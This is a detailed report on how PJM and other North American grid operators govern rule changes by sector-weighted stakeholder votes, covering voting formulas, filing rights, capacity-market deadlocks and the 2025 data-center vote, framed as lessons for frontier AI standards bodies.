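# Governing fast-moving industrial risks by stakeholder vote: the record in electricity and its lessons for frontier AI standards bodies

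## How sector-weighted voting works in electricity

Several organizations that run or protect the North American power grid are stakeholder-vote bodies, meaning that the companies, customers and other groups their rules affect vote to approve or recommend changes. Most are regional grid operators, non-profits that run a region's transmission grid and power markets. US law calls them regional transmission organizations (RTOs) or independent system operators (ISOs). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards, holds its own industry ballot. Nearly all of these bodies answer to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must accept most grid operators' rules before they take effect.

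PJM, the largest grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It uses sector-weighted voting, in which members vote within five sectors and each sector's share of yes votes counts equally toward the total. The operators in New York and New England use versions of this method with lower thresholds, while other operators treat stakeholders' views as advice.

Designers of a standards body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have to decide whether companies bound by the rules should vote on them, and how much each group's vote should count. Grid operators made those choices about 25 years ago, and the votes, lawsuits and failures that followed are largely on public record.

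### Independent, but obliged to listen

A grid operator runs power lines that others own. It decides in real time which power plants generate, sells access to the lines under a single set of terms (the tariff), runs the wholesale markets and plans new lines. The seven American operators manage about 70 percent of the country's wholesale supply, according to *The Evolution of Participatory Policymaking for Regional Power Grids* (Johnson, Lenhart and Blumsack, 2023).

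Before these operators existed, the typical utility owned the power plants, the long-distance lines and the local wires, so a rival generator could reach customers only over a competitor's lines. *Fifteen Years Later* (Helbing, 2023) traces the operators to FERC's efforts in the 1990s to end discrimination over that access. In 1996, Order 888 required line owners to offer rivals comparable service, but the owners still operated the lines, so FERC had to catch acts of favoritism one at a time. In Order 2000, issued in 1999, FERC invited utilities to hand operation of the lines to an organization with no stake in the outcome. *Why Does Governance of Regional Transmission Organizations Matter Anyway?* (Blumsack, Macey and Lenhart, 2026) calls this the structural fix and stresses that joining was voluntary.

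The current federal regulation, *Regional Transmission Organizations* (eCFR), requires the operator to be independent. The operator and its employees may not have a financial interest in any market participant. No participant or class of participants may control the operator's decisions, and the operator alone must have the authority to propose the terms of transmission service.

Customers then complained that the operators were not responsive enough. FERC responded in 2008 with Order 719. It kept the operators' independence, which it called "fundamental," but required every operator to give customers and other stakeholders a way to present their views to the board and have the board consider them. FERC would judge each operator's procedures on inclusiveness, fairness in balancing interests, representation of minority positions, and whether the operator kept listening as conditions changed.

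None of this requires operators to hold votes. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District asked FERC to require them, along with written reasons whenever an operator overrode a supermajority. FERC declined to be that specific and left the design to each region. The votes result from how the operators were formed. Federal law lets a regulated company propose its own rules, which FERC can accept, reject or attach conditions to, but not draft. Joining an operator was voluntary, so the founding utilities wrote the governance plans. PJM started in 1927 as a pool of three utilities that shared their generation, and became a company with an independent board in 1997. Its members kept part of the power to propose rules, so a rule change usually goes through their committees before reaching FERC.

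### PJM's two tiers and five sectors

The upper tier, the Board of Managers, has nine voting members plus PJM's president, who does not vote (Altenburg, 2026, *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM*). None of them may work for a PJM member or hold a financial interest in one. PJM's members elect them, however, from candidates nominated by an eight-person committee. That committee has one representative from each sector and three sitting board members, one of whom chairs it without a vote (PJM, 2026).

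The second tier is the Members Committee, PJM's top voting body. Each voting member picks the one sector that best fits its interests and can ask to change once a year. Greening and Connolly (2024), in *PJM Stakeholder Process Training*, give the size of each sector on 30 May 2024:

| Sector | Typical members | Members with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | Utilities and others that own high-voltage lines | 13 |
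| Generation owners | Owners of power plants, including utilities' generating arms | 110 |
| Electric distributors | Local utilities, some of them municipal or cooperative | 43 |
| End-use customers | Large industrial and commercial users, state consumer advocates | 38 |
| Other suppliers | Power traders, financial firms, developers with projects not yet running | 313 |

A proposal starts as a problem statement with an "issue charge", a document that sets the scope of the work. Approving the charge takes only a simple majority, a sector-weighted score of 2.50 out of 5. In April 2026, an attempt to revise one charge failed with a score of 1.929, according to draft minutes from PJM (2026). After a charge is approved, task forces and lower committees work out solutions and send them to the Markets and Reliability Committee, then to the Members Committee, and then to the board if its approval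 is needed.

In PJM's lower committees, each company in a corporate group has its own vote, votes are not weighted by sector, and a proposal needs a simple majority and must also beat the status quo. In the two senior committees, each corporate group has one vote and votes are weighted by sector. Simeone (2026), in *PJM Governance*, calculated from July 2020 membership figures that supply-side sectors held 88 percent of all potential votes in the lower committees. Simeone argues that, as a result, suppliers' proposals pass the lower committees and customers then block them in the senior ones. This is plausible but hard to test, because PJM publishes only the overall outcome of lower-committee votes.

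### The formula, and who can block

Each sector's score is its yes votes divided by its yes and no votes together. Abstentions and absences drop out. A motion passes if

yes₁/(yes₁ + no₁) + … + yes₅/(yes₅ + no₅) > 0.667 × 5 = 3.335

The total must exceed 3.335. The Operating Agreement text in PJM's *Operating Agreement Revisions for MC Resolutions Proposal* (2021) sets the threshold at 0.667 times the number of participating sectors, so it would fall to 2.668 out of 4 if one sector did not take part. Board elections use 0.5 instead of 0.667.

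On 25 September 2025 the Markets and Reliability Committee, which uses the same formula, voted on how to divide certain costs that arose from Department of Energy orders. The results sheet from PJM (2025) has these figures:

| Sector | Yes | No | Abstain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric distributors | 17 | 9 | 4 | 0.654 |
| Transmission owners | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.778 |
| Other suppliers | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
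| Generation owners | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| End-use customers | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Total | 48 | 15 | 17 | 3.632 |

The motion passed, although four of the five end-use customers who took a side voted against it. If all 17 abstainers had voted no, the total would have been 3.09 and the motion would have failed, even with the same 48 yes votes. Seven companies held the entire weight of the other suppliers, a sector that had more than 300 voting members the year before.

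One sector cannot block a motion alone. Even if it votes unanimously against, the other four can contribute up to 4.0, and the motion passes if their support averages above 83 percent. Two sectors can block a motion, because if both vote unanimously against it, the other three can contribute at most 3.0, which is too little to pass. Two sectors that are not unanimous can still defeat a proposal that everyone else supports if their combined score is 0.335 or less.

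The threshold is two-thirds of the sector total, not of the membership, though people often call it simply a two-thirds supermajority. If all 517 members in the May 2024 figures voted, 39 of them could block a motion that the other 478 supported. With all 13 transmission owners and 26 of the 38 end-use customers voting no, the transmission owners would score 0, the end-use customers 0.316 and the other three sectors 3.0 combined, for a total of 3.316, which is just below the threshold. A motion could also pass with the support of about a quarter of the members. If every transmission owner, distributor and end-use customer voted yes, it would need only 37 of the 110 generation owners, even with all 313 other suppliers against it.

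Actual totals are unlikely to be this lopsided, since most members do not vote. Blumsack's *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*, a July 2026 filing with FERC, cites a finding that about 60 percent of eligible members cast no vote in the Members Committee over thirteen years. Still, studies of the committee's votes found two fairly stable coalitions on contentious questions, one of generation and transmission owners and the other of distributors and end-use customers. Each has repeatedly stopped changes it opposed.

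In Order 2000, FERC advised that where market participants sit on a grid operator's board, no one class should be able to veto a decision and no two classes should be able to force one through. PJM's Members Committee is not a board, but its voting formula would meet both conditions. Neither condition prevents two classes from blocking a decision together.

Blumsack proposes lowering the threshold to 3.0, which would remain a supermajority. If the total still had to exceed the threshold, two fully united sectors could continue to block a proposal that the other three backed unanimously, because the total would be exactly 3.0. A single defector from either sector would be enough to pass it.

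### Filing rights, and which votes bind

The effect of a failed vote depends on who holds the filing rights, the legal power to propose a rule change to FERC under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act. If a company shows that its proposal is just and reasonable, FERC generally has to accept it, even if the commissioners would have preferred a different one. So whoever holds the filing rights chooses which of the acceptable rules to propose, and when.

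Everyone else must use Section 206. Anyone can file a complaint under it, and FERC can open a case on its own initiative, but a complainant must first prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable, and then that the replacement is just and reasonable. Greening and Connolly warn PJM's members that proving the alternative is better is not enough. An outdated or clumsy rule can therefore survive a Section 206 case as long as it is still just and reasonable.

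PJM's rules sit in four documents, and the filing rights differ from one to the next:

| Document | Main contents | Who can file under Section 205 | Members Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Agreement | Voting process, board elections, energy market, regional transmission planning | PJM, but only with the Members Committee's approval | Binding |
| Tariff | Transmission service, connection of new plants, capacity market | PJM; transmission owners for their own revenues and rate design | Advisory |
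| Reliability Assurance Agreement | Duty of power suppliers to secure enough capacity for their customers | PJM, with the board's approval | Advisory |
| Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement | Terms on which owners hand PJM control of their lines | The transmission owners | None |

A binding vote decides whether a rule change can go to FERC in the ordinary way, and an advisory vote only informs the board. The cost-sharing vote of September 2025, which scored 3.632, was advisory because it concerned the Reliability Assurance Agreement. The rules for the capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year, are in the Tariff, and the board can change them after a failed vote. It cannot do that with the Operating Agreement, which contains the voting rules. Members can also send a change to that agreement to FERC without the board's consent by a two-thirds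 vote, according to Blumsack and colleagues.

PJM's board has to use Section 206 to amend the Operating Agreement against the members' wishes, according to a PJM fact sheet (2025). In 2024 PJM tried to move its transmission planning rules from the Operating Agreement to the Tariff, where it could change them without the members' approval. The Members Committee voted against the move on 6 May, and all 19 end-use customers who attended voted no, according to PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2024). On 21 June PJM (2024) filed a Section 206 complaint against its own agreement. FERC denied the complaint in December in its *Order Rejecting Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement Amendments and Denying Complaint* (2024).

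FERC has little power to redistribute the filing rights. In *Atlantic City Electric Co. v. FERC* (2002), a federal appeals court held that FERC could not make utilities give up their Section 205 rights as a condition of joining a grid operator, so those rights can be transferred only with the utilities' consent.

### Deadlock, capture, crisis response and backstop

Four measures make it possible to compare one stakeholder-vote body with another.

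Deadlock is a vote, or a series of votes, in which no option passes, including the option of no change. The old rule then stays in force, which suits whoever benefits from it. A failed motion alone is not a deadlock, since most members may prefer the current rule. The two are easy to confuse at PJM, because a sheet marked "failed" can mean that nearly everyone was opposed or that two sectors were, and readers have to check the sector scores to tell which.

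Incumbent capture means that established firms use the rules, or the process for changing them, to protect their position against customers, newcomers or the public. Peskoe argues in *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* that regional governance, particularly control over transmission, is impeding innovation that could challenge incumbents. Blumsack's review of the voting studies finds that no single constituency wins consistently in the Members Committee, but it also cites research by Welton and by Walters and Kleit that found the system favors the incumbents who helped design it. These findings are compatible because a rule that lets several groups block changes protects whichever of them has the most to lose, and that is often the established firms. Showing capture therefore requires identifying who gained when a particular change failed, rather than counting wins and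 losses.

Crisis response is the time a body takes to put a working new rule in place after a shock such as a price spike, a shortage or a blackout. Who wrote the rule also matters, because a fast repair by a legislature is not a success for stakeholder voting.

A backstop is the power of a board, regulator or legislature to act when the vote fails. PJM has several. One is the Enhanced Liaison Committee, in which members argue a contentious issue directly before the board. PJM's *Stakeholder Process Uses Structured Problem Solving* specifies that the Members Committee does not vote in this process. Johnson and colleagues knew of one use of it in 2023. Another is the Critical Issue Fast Path, a shorter process in which members vote but the board decides. Both work best for the Tariff, where the board can file whatever it chooses. For the Operating Agreement, the last resort is FERC, which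 has to meet the Section 206 burden like any other complainant.

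## PJM's capacity market votes, 2011 to 2023

Members voted on PJM's capacity market rules in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023 and could not agree on a package in any of those years. Because the board can change these rules without the members' approval, the votes show how often opposed sectors block each other and how much harm a deadlock does when someone else can decide.

### What suppliers and buyers disagree about

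PJM holds its main capacity auction three years before it needs the power. Power plant owners, and firms that pay customers to cut their use at peak times, offer capacity at a price. PJM buys enough to cover expected peak demand plus a safety margin, pays every accepted seller the same price, and charges the cost to the companies that serve end customers.

In this auction, PJM draws a demand curve instead of taking bids from buyers. The curve sets how much PJM will pay as supply gets scarcer, and members argue over its shape. One main input is the cost of new entry, which FERC's *Order Accepting, Rejecting, and Suspending Tariff Provisions* (2012) defines as the yearly cost of building and maintaining a new plant, here one with two gas turbines. The net cost of new entry is that cost minus what the plant would earn by selling energy.

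Yoo and Blumsack (2018), in *Can capacity markets be designed by democracy?*, reduce the curve to two points. Price b applies when the capacity on offer exactly meets the target. Price a, the cap, applies when it falls 4 percent short. If it falls α percent short, with α between 0 and 4, the auction clears at

price = b + (α/4) × (a − b)

Raising a or b therefore tends to raise the price. Generators earn that price on each unit they sell, and distributors and end-use customers pay it, so the two sides want opposite changes. A higher price also benefits buyers by attracting more plants and making blackouts less likely. But that benefit comes years later and is shared by everyone on the grid, while specific companies have to pay the higher price in the year it applies.

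### Six ballots in October 2011

PJM's rules required a review of the curve every three years. For the 2011 review PJM hired the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, which found that the market was attracting enough capacity but recommended changes to the curve and its inputs. PJM (2011) reports that the Markets and Reliability Committee held twenty special sessions on the capacity market between July and November.

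The Members Committee voted on 20 October. Yoo and Blumsack give the date and the scores in *RTO Governance and Capacity Market Outcomes*. A package needed a score above 3.335 to pass. Package 1 was PJM's own proposal. Packages 1 and 10 would have tended to raise prices, and Packages 11, 12 and 13 to lower them.

| Option | Transmission owners | Generation owners | End-use customers | Electric distributors | Other suppliers | Total |
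|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.336 |
| Package 1 (PJM) | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 2.300 |
| Package 10 | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0 | 0 | 0.323 | 1.787 |
| Package 11 | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.235 | 2.301 |
| Package 12 | 0.167 | 0.231 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.250 | 2.561 |
| Package 13 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 | 3.113 |

All six packages failed. No end-use customer or distributor voted for either of the packages that would have raised prices. Package 13 came closest to passing, and would have passed under the threshold of 3.0 that Blumsack now proposes.

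The no-change option scored lowest, although its curve was close to that of Package 11, which scored almost seven times as high. Yoo and Blumsack find this somewhat surprising and point to broad dissatisfaction with the market at the time. Voters may also have acted tactically, since both sides had an option they liked better. They had little to lose by rejecting the old curve, because PJM could file a new one regardless of the vote.

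PJM filed its own package on 1 December 2011, six weeks after the vote. On 30 January 2012 FERC accepted the new curve, including a rule that the price cap could not fall below the gross cost of new entry. It rejected a new method from the stakeholder process for calculating a region-wide cost of new entry, because PJM had not supported it. FERC also ordered a hearing and settlement talks on the updated cost figures for individual areas. Consumer advocates supported these figures, while several power companies called them unreasonably low. According to PJM (2013), the parties settled in November 2012 and FERC accepted the settlement on 31 January 2013. The new curve took effect one day before PJM had to publish the terms of its next auction, so the deadlock did not delay an auction.

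### The rounds that followed

Yoo and Blumsack write that the process "basically repeated itself in 2014 and 2018", but they give no scores for either year. The consultants had a stronger case for change in 2014, when Brattle's simulation of the market showed that the existing curve would not meet the industry's usual reliability target, an average of no more than one shortage event in ten years. PJM filed a revised curve that September, and FERC approved it (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Changes to PJM Capacity Market*, 2014). The failure of 2011 had made PJM wary of voting, so for a later review of the market's design it used the Enhanced Liaison Committee, which takes no vote.

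In 2019 the dispute was over reserves, the spare capacity that PJM keeps ready to cover sudden losses of supply. A compromise on how to price them won broad support in a lower committee but failed at the senior level. Reserve rules are in the Operating Agreement, so the board had to take the harder route of a Section 206 filing, which it made in March 2019. FERC ruled for PJM in May 2020 and adopted most of its proposed replacement. In December 2021, with different commissioners, FERC reversed its approval of the new pricing curves, the most disputed part.

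The 2023 vote followed Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Gas-fired plants accounted for 70 percent of the outages in PJM during the storm, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection Board Proposes Market Reforms* (2023). In February 2023 the board opened a Critical Issue Fast Path, a process that ends in an advisory vote. The board also cited a PJM study of the risk that plant retirements and rising demand could leave the region short of capacity.

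Six months later, on 23 August, members held 18 votes on 20 proposals. Three similar proposals to keep most of the existing rules for the time being shared one vote, which scored 2.801, the highest of the day, according to PJM's *Members Committee Two Hundred Forty-third Meeting* (2023). PJM's proposal for an annual market came second with 2.052, and no other reached 2.0. Seven scored below 0.7, including both from Constellation, a large owner of nuclear plants, at 0.161 and 0.200.

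The vote divided suppliers from buyers less cleanly than the 2011 vote had. Generation owners voted 14 to 7 for PJM's annual proposal, with 14 abstaining. Transmission owners voted 8 to 3 for it, and end-use customers voted 14 to 2 against it. The consumer-side package scored only 1.250, so customers were not united behind an alternative either.

The members' most popular option had been to keep most of the old rules for the time being, but on 27 September the board told PJM to file a set of reforms. The chief one was a stricter method of accreditation, the calculation of how much capacity each plant can sell given how reliably it runs. PJM split the reforms into two filings. FERC accepted the accreditation filing in January 2024 and a week later rejected the other, which covered sellers' offers and penalties.

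### A model of the 2011 deadlock

Yoo and Blumsack tested whether the 2011 outcome was predictable from the voters' financial interests. They had individual companies' votes, and they assumed that each company would support any proposal that raised its own capacity market profit.

Generation owners gain when a or b in the price formula goes up, and distributors and end-use customers lose, so the predictions for these three sectors follow directly. Transmission owners' votes are harder to predict because 11 of the 12 that voted also owned power plants and served customers, directly or through a parent company. The model compares a score for the size of each owner's generating business with one for its customer-serving business. It predicts that nine would side with the generators and three with the customers.

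The other suppliers were the most mixed sector. Eight of the 45 that voted were firms that sell customers' promises to cut demand, so the model treats them as generators. It leaves the other 37 undecided, most of them traders and financial firms with no obvious stake in the capacity price.

Adding up the sector weights gives each side's strength:

| Side | Transmission owners | Generation owners | Distributors | End-use customers | Other suppliers | Total |
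|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.178 | 1.928 |
| Customers | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.250 |

Blocking a proposal takes a score of 1.665 in the vote, so suppliers and customers could each veto anything. Even with the support of every undecided firm, a price-cutting package would reach only 3.072 and a price-raising one only 2.750, so neither would pass. No package could satisfy both sides, because the changes that make suppliers money are the same ones that cost customers money. Yoo and Blumsack conclude that the voting structure makes passing capacity market reforms "virtually impossible".

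Package 13 scored 3.113, higher than the model predicted any proposal could, because some suppliers did not vote as expected. Four generation owners, one transmission owner and two demand-reduction firms voted for the package. Yoo and Blumsack attributed similar unexpected votes on Package 10 to municipal utilities and industrial companies that had joined the generation sector because they owned plants but also bought power for their own use.

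These defections left the supplier side without a veto of its own, so the outcome depended on the undecided firms. Six suppliers abstained on Package 13, and 20 of the other 39 voted yes. If all other votes had stayed the same, 29 would have been enough to pass it. Nine companies could therefore have changed the capacity price for a region of 13 states, and those companies were probably from the group with the least direct interest in that price.

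The model is based on votes from only one meeting, on an issue that Yoo and Blumsack call politically fraught. It treats each vote as independent, though the same companies meet every month and can trade favors. It makes no prediction about the no-change option, which by definition adds nothing to anyone's profit. "Virtually impossible" is also too strong as a general claim. In the first Critical Issue Fast Path, held in 2021, members considered nine proposals on the minimum offer price rule, which sets a minimum price for some sellers' capacity offers. PJM's proposal received the highest vote and, according to PJM, broad consensus, and the board adopted it.

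### The same votes under other rules

Blumsack and Yoo, in *RTO Governance Structures Can Affect Capacity Market Outcomes*, applied other voting rules to the 2011 votes to see whether they would have produced a decision. New York's operator has a lower threshold than PJM, 58 percent, and slightly different sector weights. Under its rules, Package 13 would have passed with 60.4 percent, and the other five options would still have failed.

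They also simulated three forms of ranked voting, which needed a full order of preference from each company. Most of the 108 companies had voted consistently enough to supply one. Customers ranked the packages from lowest price to highest, and suppliers did the reverse. For 11 companies that had abstained repeatedly and 12 that had voted inconsistently, they filled the gaps at random in each of 1,000 runs. Package 13 won every run under two of the methods and more than 80 percent under the third.

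To estimate what this would have meant for prices, Blumsack and Yoo built a supply curve from PJM's published results for the 2015/16 delivery year:

| Curve | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $128.90 | 164,340 |
| Package 1, which PJM filed | $130.64 | 164,470 |
| Package 13, the members' favorite | $125.93 | 164,110 |

Packages 1 and 13 differ by 3.6 percent in price and 0.2 percent in capacity. The paper estimates the difference at $256 million for one year, but the daily totals in its table imply about $300 million. The result depends heavily on the supply curve. When Blumsack and Yoo made supply more responsive to price, the difference between Package 13 and no change fell from $2.97 to $0.66 per megawatt-day.

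The simulation assumes that companies would vote the same way under a different rule, which Blumsack and Yoo acknowledge is a strong assumption. Suppliers who knew that 58 percent was enough would have worked harder to win over traders, and customers might have proposed something bolder than Package 13. The simulation therefore shows that the threshold decided the outcome of these ballots, but not what members would have proposed under another threshold. Blumsack and Yoo do not argue that the simulated outcome would have been better for the system. In earlier slides, they attribute 2 to 4 percent of PJM's *excess* capacity to the way it makes its rules, without showing the calculation.

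### Who votes, and with whom

*By A Show of (Which) Hands* (Teti and Blumsack, 2024) found that 321 of 595 PJM member companies, or 54 percent, cast no top-level votes from 2010 to 2019. Blumsack has also given a figure of about 60 percent over thirteen years. Turnout is low on major questions too. In the 2025 vote on data centers, 113 of 525 eligible members voted for or against (PJM, 2026).

*By Show of (Which) Hands* (Teti 2021), an earlier thesis on the same data, used regressions to examine which companies took part. Owners of renewable plants voted less than owners of gas plants, the established technology. Many companies voted mainly when an issue affected their own revenue, which fits a cost-benefit explanation better than civic duty. The ownership data are a weakness because they come largely from 2018 but are matched to votes from a whole decade.

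Some people represent several members, so the votes involve fewer people than companies. PJM's minutes for 23 August 2023 list the person who represented each voting member. One person represented industrial companies and another represented state consumer offices, and together they accounted for 15 of the 18 end-use customers present. A third person represented 15 of the 32 electric distributors.

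*Measuring Stakeholder Voting Coalition Stability in Regional Transmission Organizations*, by Blumsack and Johnson, treats the voting record as a network. Each company is a point, and the line between two companies gets heavier each time they vote the same way. An algorithm then sorts the companies into groups whose members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

In PJM, it found a tight group of distributors and end-use customers, both on capacity questions and on everything else. The group made up mostly of generation owners was far looser on capacity questions, with a density of internal agreement of 0.03 against 0.19 for the customer group. Blumsack and Johnson suggest that generators split because a single rule can help one type of plant and hurt another, while nearly every distributor faces a higher bill. The attendance list suggests a further reason, since companies that share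 a representative are likely to vote alike. But 11 end-use customers fell outside the customer group on capacity questions, and nine of them were state consumer advocates.

Blumsack and Johnson then divided the capacity votes into three periods and measured how often pairs of companies stayed in the same voting group, or in different groups, from one period to the next. New York's groups in the first and last periods matched closely, with a score of 0.83 out of 1, while PJM's matched little better than chance. The PJM result is hard to reconcile with permanent, opposing blocs of suppliers and customers, but the evidence is thin. It covers only 16 PJM capacity votes, and the smallest comparison includes just 65 companies that voted in both periods. PJM had also moved some market design votes to a committee that does not publish how each company voted. The evidence for a customer bloc is stronger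 than the evidence for a supplier bloc. Suppliers seem to form an alliance on some issues and split on others.

### How often ordinary proposals pass

Most member votes are less divisive. The day after the 2023 deadlock, the Markets and Reliability Committee passed a technical Tariff change with a score of 4.221 and at least two-thirds support in every sector, according to PJM (2023).

PJM's own review of its senior committees found that 66 of 75 issues (88 percent) passed between 2023 and mid-2026, many of them by acclamation, without a counted vote. PJM argues that its process often works well and is "not fundamentally broken", but can stall on complex issues with a lot of money at stake. The failures included the 2023 capacity reforms, reserve requirements, the financial assumptions behind the cost of new entry, the accreditation method and other issues of similar importance. A rule on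 when demand-reduction firms must be available failed in May 2024 but passed that August after further work.

Teti and Blumsack's data give a much lower pass rate, 25 of 46 votes, or 54 percent. PJM counts issues, including those approved by acclamation, so the votes of 23 August 2023 count as one failure. Teti and Blumsack count each formal ballot separately, so a single meeting like that of October 2011 can add six failures. PJM's figure is the better guide to whether a typical proposal passes, but it gives a minor correction the same weight as an overhaul of the capacity market, so its nine failures are more useful than its 66 successes for judging votes on contested rules.

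### Harm or delay

The deadlocks over the capacity market mostly caused short delays. FERC accepted a new curve about three months after the 2011 vote and a new accreditation method about five months after the 2023 vote. PJM's ability to act without the members' consent mattered. If it had needed their consent in 2014, the old curve could have stayed in force, and Brattle's simulation indicates that the old curve would have left the region below its reliability target.

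The deadlocks affected who got their way. In 2011 PJM filed a package that scored 2.300 when another had scored 3.113. If the simulated prices are roughly right, the choice cost buyers a few hundred million dollars in one year, in exchange for slightly more capacity. Whether buyers were worse off overall depends on what that extra capacity was worth, which the simulation does not measure. The backstop also discouraged compromise. Generation owners had given PJM's package 0.833, and as long as they expected PJM to file it, they had little reason to accept Package 13.

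The stronger evidence of harm comes from reserves, where PJM cannot file rules without the members. After FERC's reversal in 2021, PJM and its members started again in October 2023 with a new task force. By July 2026 the task force had met 42 times and two smaller changes had passed, and PJM was aiming for a Members Committee vote that October. PJM reports that its reserves performed poorly during this period while its need for them grew. However, PJM is asking FERC for the power to file such rules on its own, so it has an interest in describing the delay as harmful, and it does not quantify the damage in its comments. The members are also not solely to blame for the lost years, since FERC approved the earlier pricing curves and then withdrew its approval.

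## PJM's vote on data centers, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 PJM's board asked its members how the grid should take on data centers that want power sooner than anyone can build plants to supply it. It used the Critical Issue Fast Path, a short process with an advisory vote, which had ended in deadlock over capacity reforms in 2023. The members deadlocked again, rejecting all twelve proposals, and the board wrote its own plan. In early December 2026 the parts of that plan most directly about data centers were still not in force.

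### Demand outran supply

PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the world. In late 2025 data center demand in the region was heading toward 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Members of America’s Largest Power Grid Can’t Agree* (2025). By July 2026 PJM was projecting about 70 gigawatts of new demand from large customers of all kinds by 2038. About 15 gigawatts of generating capacity had retired since 2022. A large new plant takes five to seven years to bring online, according to Jon Gordon of the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, quoted in Utility Dive.

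Capacity prices rose along with the forecasts. Capacity for the year starting in June 2024 had cost $28.92 per megawatt-day in most of the region. The July 2024 auction, for the following year, cleared at $269.92. The two auctions of 2025, in July and December, cleared at $329.17 and $333.44, the most that a temporary price cap allowed. The December auction also left PJM 6,600 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to the American Public Power Association. No earlier auction had fallen short. The next auction, with results in July 2026, also fell short.

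In its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (16 January 2026), PJM's board observed that many developers with signed connection agreements were not moving quickly to construction, despite high prices that are supposed to attract new plants. It partly blamed the auction, which commits PJM to pay for only one year, and frequent rule changes.

PJM had warned of a shortage in February 2023, in the study that the American Public Power Association links to that year's fast path.

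### The twelve packages

PJM's board opened the new fast path on 8 August 2025 and wanted to file a proposal with FERC by December, according to PJM's *Committees & Groups*. That would have put the rules in place before the capacity auction then scheduled for June 2026.

PJM first proposed a compulsory plan under which it would buy no capacity for new data centers, and they would have to cut their use at peak hours. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Set to Vote on Official Proposal* (2025), PJM withdrew this plan during the process and turned to a voluntary scheme called price responsive demand, which encourages large users to cut consumption when the grid is under stress.

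The Members Committee voted on 19 November. Sponsors gave up their chance to summarize their proposals, nobody objected to skipping the discussion, and members went straight to twelve separate ballots. A package needed more than 3.335. PJM's *Minutes* (2025) call the votes "informational" and record these scores:

| Package | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative | 2.333 |
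| PJM's market monitor | 1.994 |
| PJM | 1.933 |
| Data Center Coalition, Pennsylvania governor's office, Exelon and PPL | 1.904 |
| LS Power | 1.176 |
| Pennsylvania and Maryland consumer advocates | 1.123 |
| PJM Legislators' Collaborative and NRDC | 1.012 |
| Joint stakeholder proposal, presented by Constellation | 0.836 |
| East Kentucky Power Cooperative | 0.574 |
| Dominion | 0.426 |
| PSEG | 0.412 |
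| Demand response coalition | 0.261 |

The highest-scoring package was one of the narrowest, dealing only with price responsive demand. The next three were comprehensive plans, with scores within 0.09 of each other. The market monitor, an independent watchdog over competition in PJM's markets, wanted the strictest approach to new data centers. In a separate complaint to FERC, it argued that PJM should have the authority to refuse large customers it could not serve reliably. The ballot had no option for keeping the existing rules, so the vote did not measure how many members preferred them.

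Organizations without a vote could still sponsor packages, as the Pennsylvania governor's office and NRDC, an environmental group, both did. Google and Microsoft sent people to the meeting but also had no vote. Amazon voted through its power-trading company, which belongs to the other suppliers sector, supporting PJM's package and opposing the monitor's.

### Who opposed what

PJM publishes the votes of each sector and company for individual ballots. The results for PJM's own package and for the monitor's package compare as follows, with votes in the order yes, no, abstain:

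| Sector | PJM's package | Score | Monitor's package | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 1, 9, 10 | 0.100 | 8, 2, 10 | 0.800 |
| Electric distributors | 5, 4, 24 | 0.556 | 16, 1, 16 | 0.941 |
| Transmission owners | 2, 6, 2 | 0.250 | 0, 8, 1 | 0.000 |
| Generation owners | 10, 16, 6 | 0.385 | 1, 25, 6 | 0.038 |
| Other suppliers | 9, 5, 4 | 0.643 | 3, 11, 4 | 0.214 |
| Total | 27, 40, 46 | 1.933 | 28, 47, 37 | 1.994 |

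The monitor's package split the members much as the capacity votes of 2011 had. Distributors and end-use customers supported it by 24 votes to 3, and transmission and generation owners opposed it by 33 to 1. Nine consumer advocates voted against PJM's package, as did most of the generation and transmission owners who took a position. Eight of those advocates voted for the monitor's package, and the ninth, Kentucky's attorney general, opposed both.

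Of 520 eligible members, 118 attended, and only 67 of them voted yes or no on PJM's package. Nearly all the big industrial customers abstained on both packages, and about two dozen small municipal and cooperative utilities abstained on PJM's package.

Those abstentions did not cause the deadlock, though. Even if every abstainer had voted yes, both packages would have failed, with PJM's scoring 3.05 and the monitor's 2.59. Eight of the other ten packages scored below 1.2. For example, one of nine transmission owners and one of eighteen end-use customers supported the East Kentucky package, according to PJM's results.

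### The board's own plan

The board reviewed the twelve packages on 24 November and met again on 5 December. By 8 January it was discussing the text that would announce its solution, according to that day's minutes (PJM, 2026).

A week later, on 15 January, the governors of PJM's states and the interior and energy secretaries, acting for the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, signed a statement of principles urging PJM to change its rules on large customers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand*. The board published its decision the next day. Judging by the minutes, the statement itself is unlikely to have shaped the main lines of that decision, although the governors had been pressing PJM in the preceding months.

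The board defined a large load as new demand of 50 megawatts or more at one connection point. It declined to limit data center growth or put new data centers in a queue. Data centers that brought enough new generation could use a faster route for connecting that generation. Others could still connect, but in a shortage the utilities would cut their supply before PJM called on customers it pays to reduce demand. PJM called this "connect and manage". PJM would set how much each area had to cut, and the utilities would choose which customers to cut, because PJM has no authority over individual retail customers.

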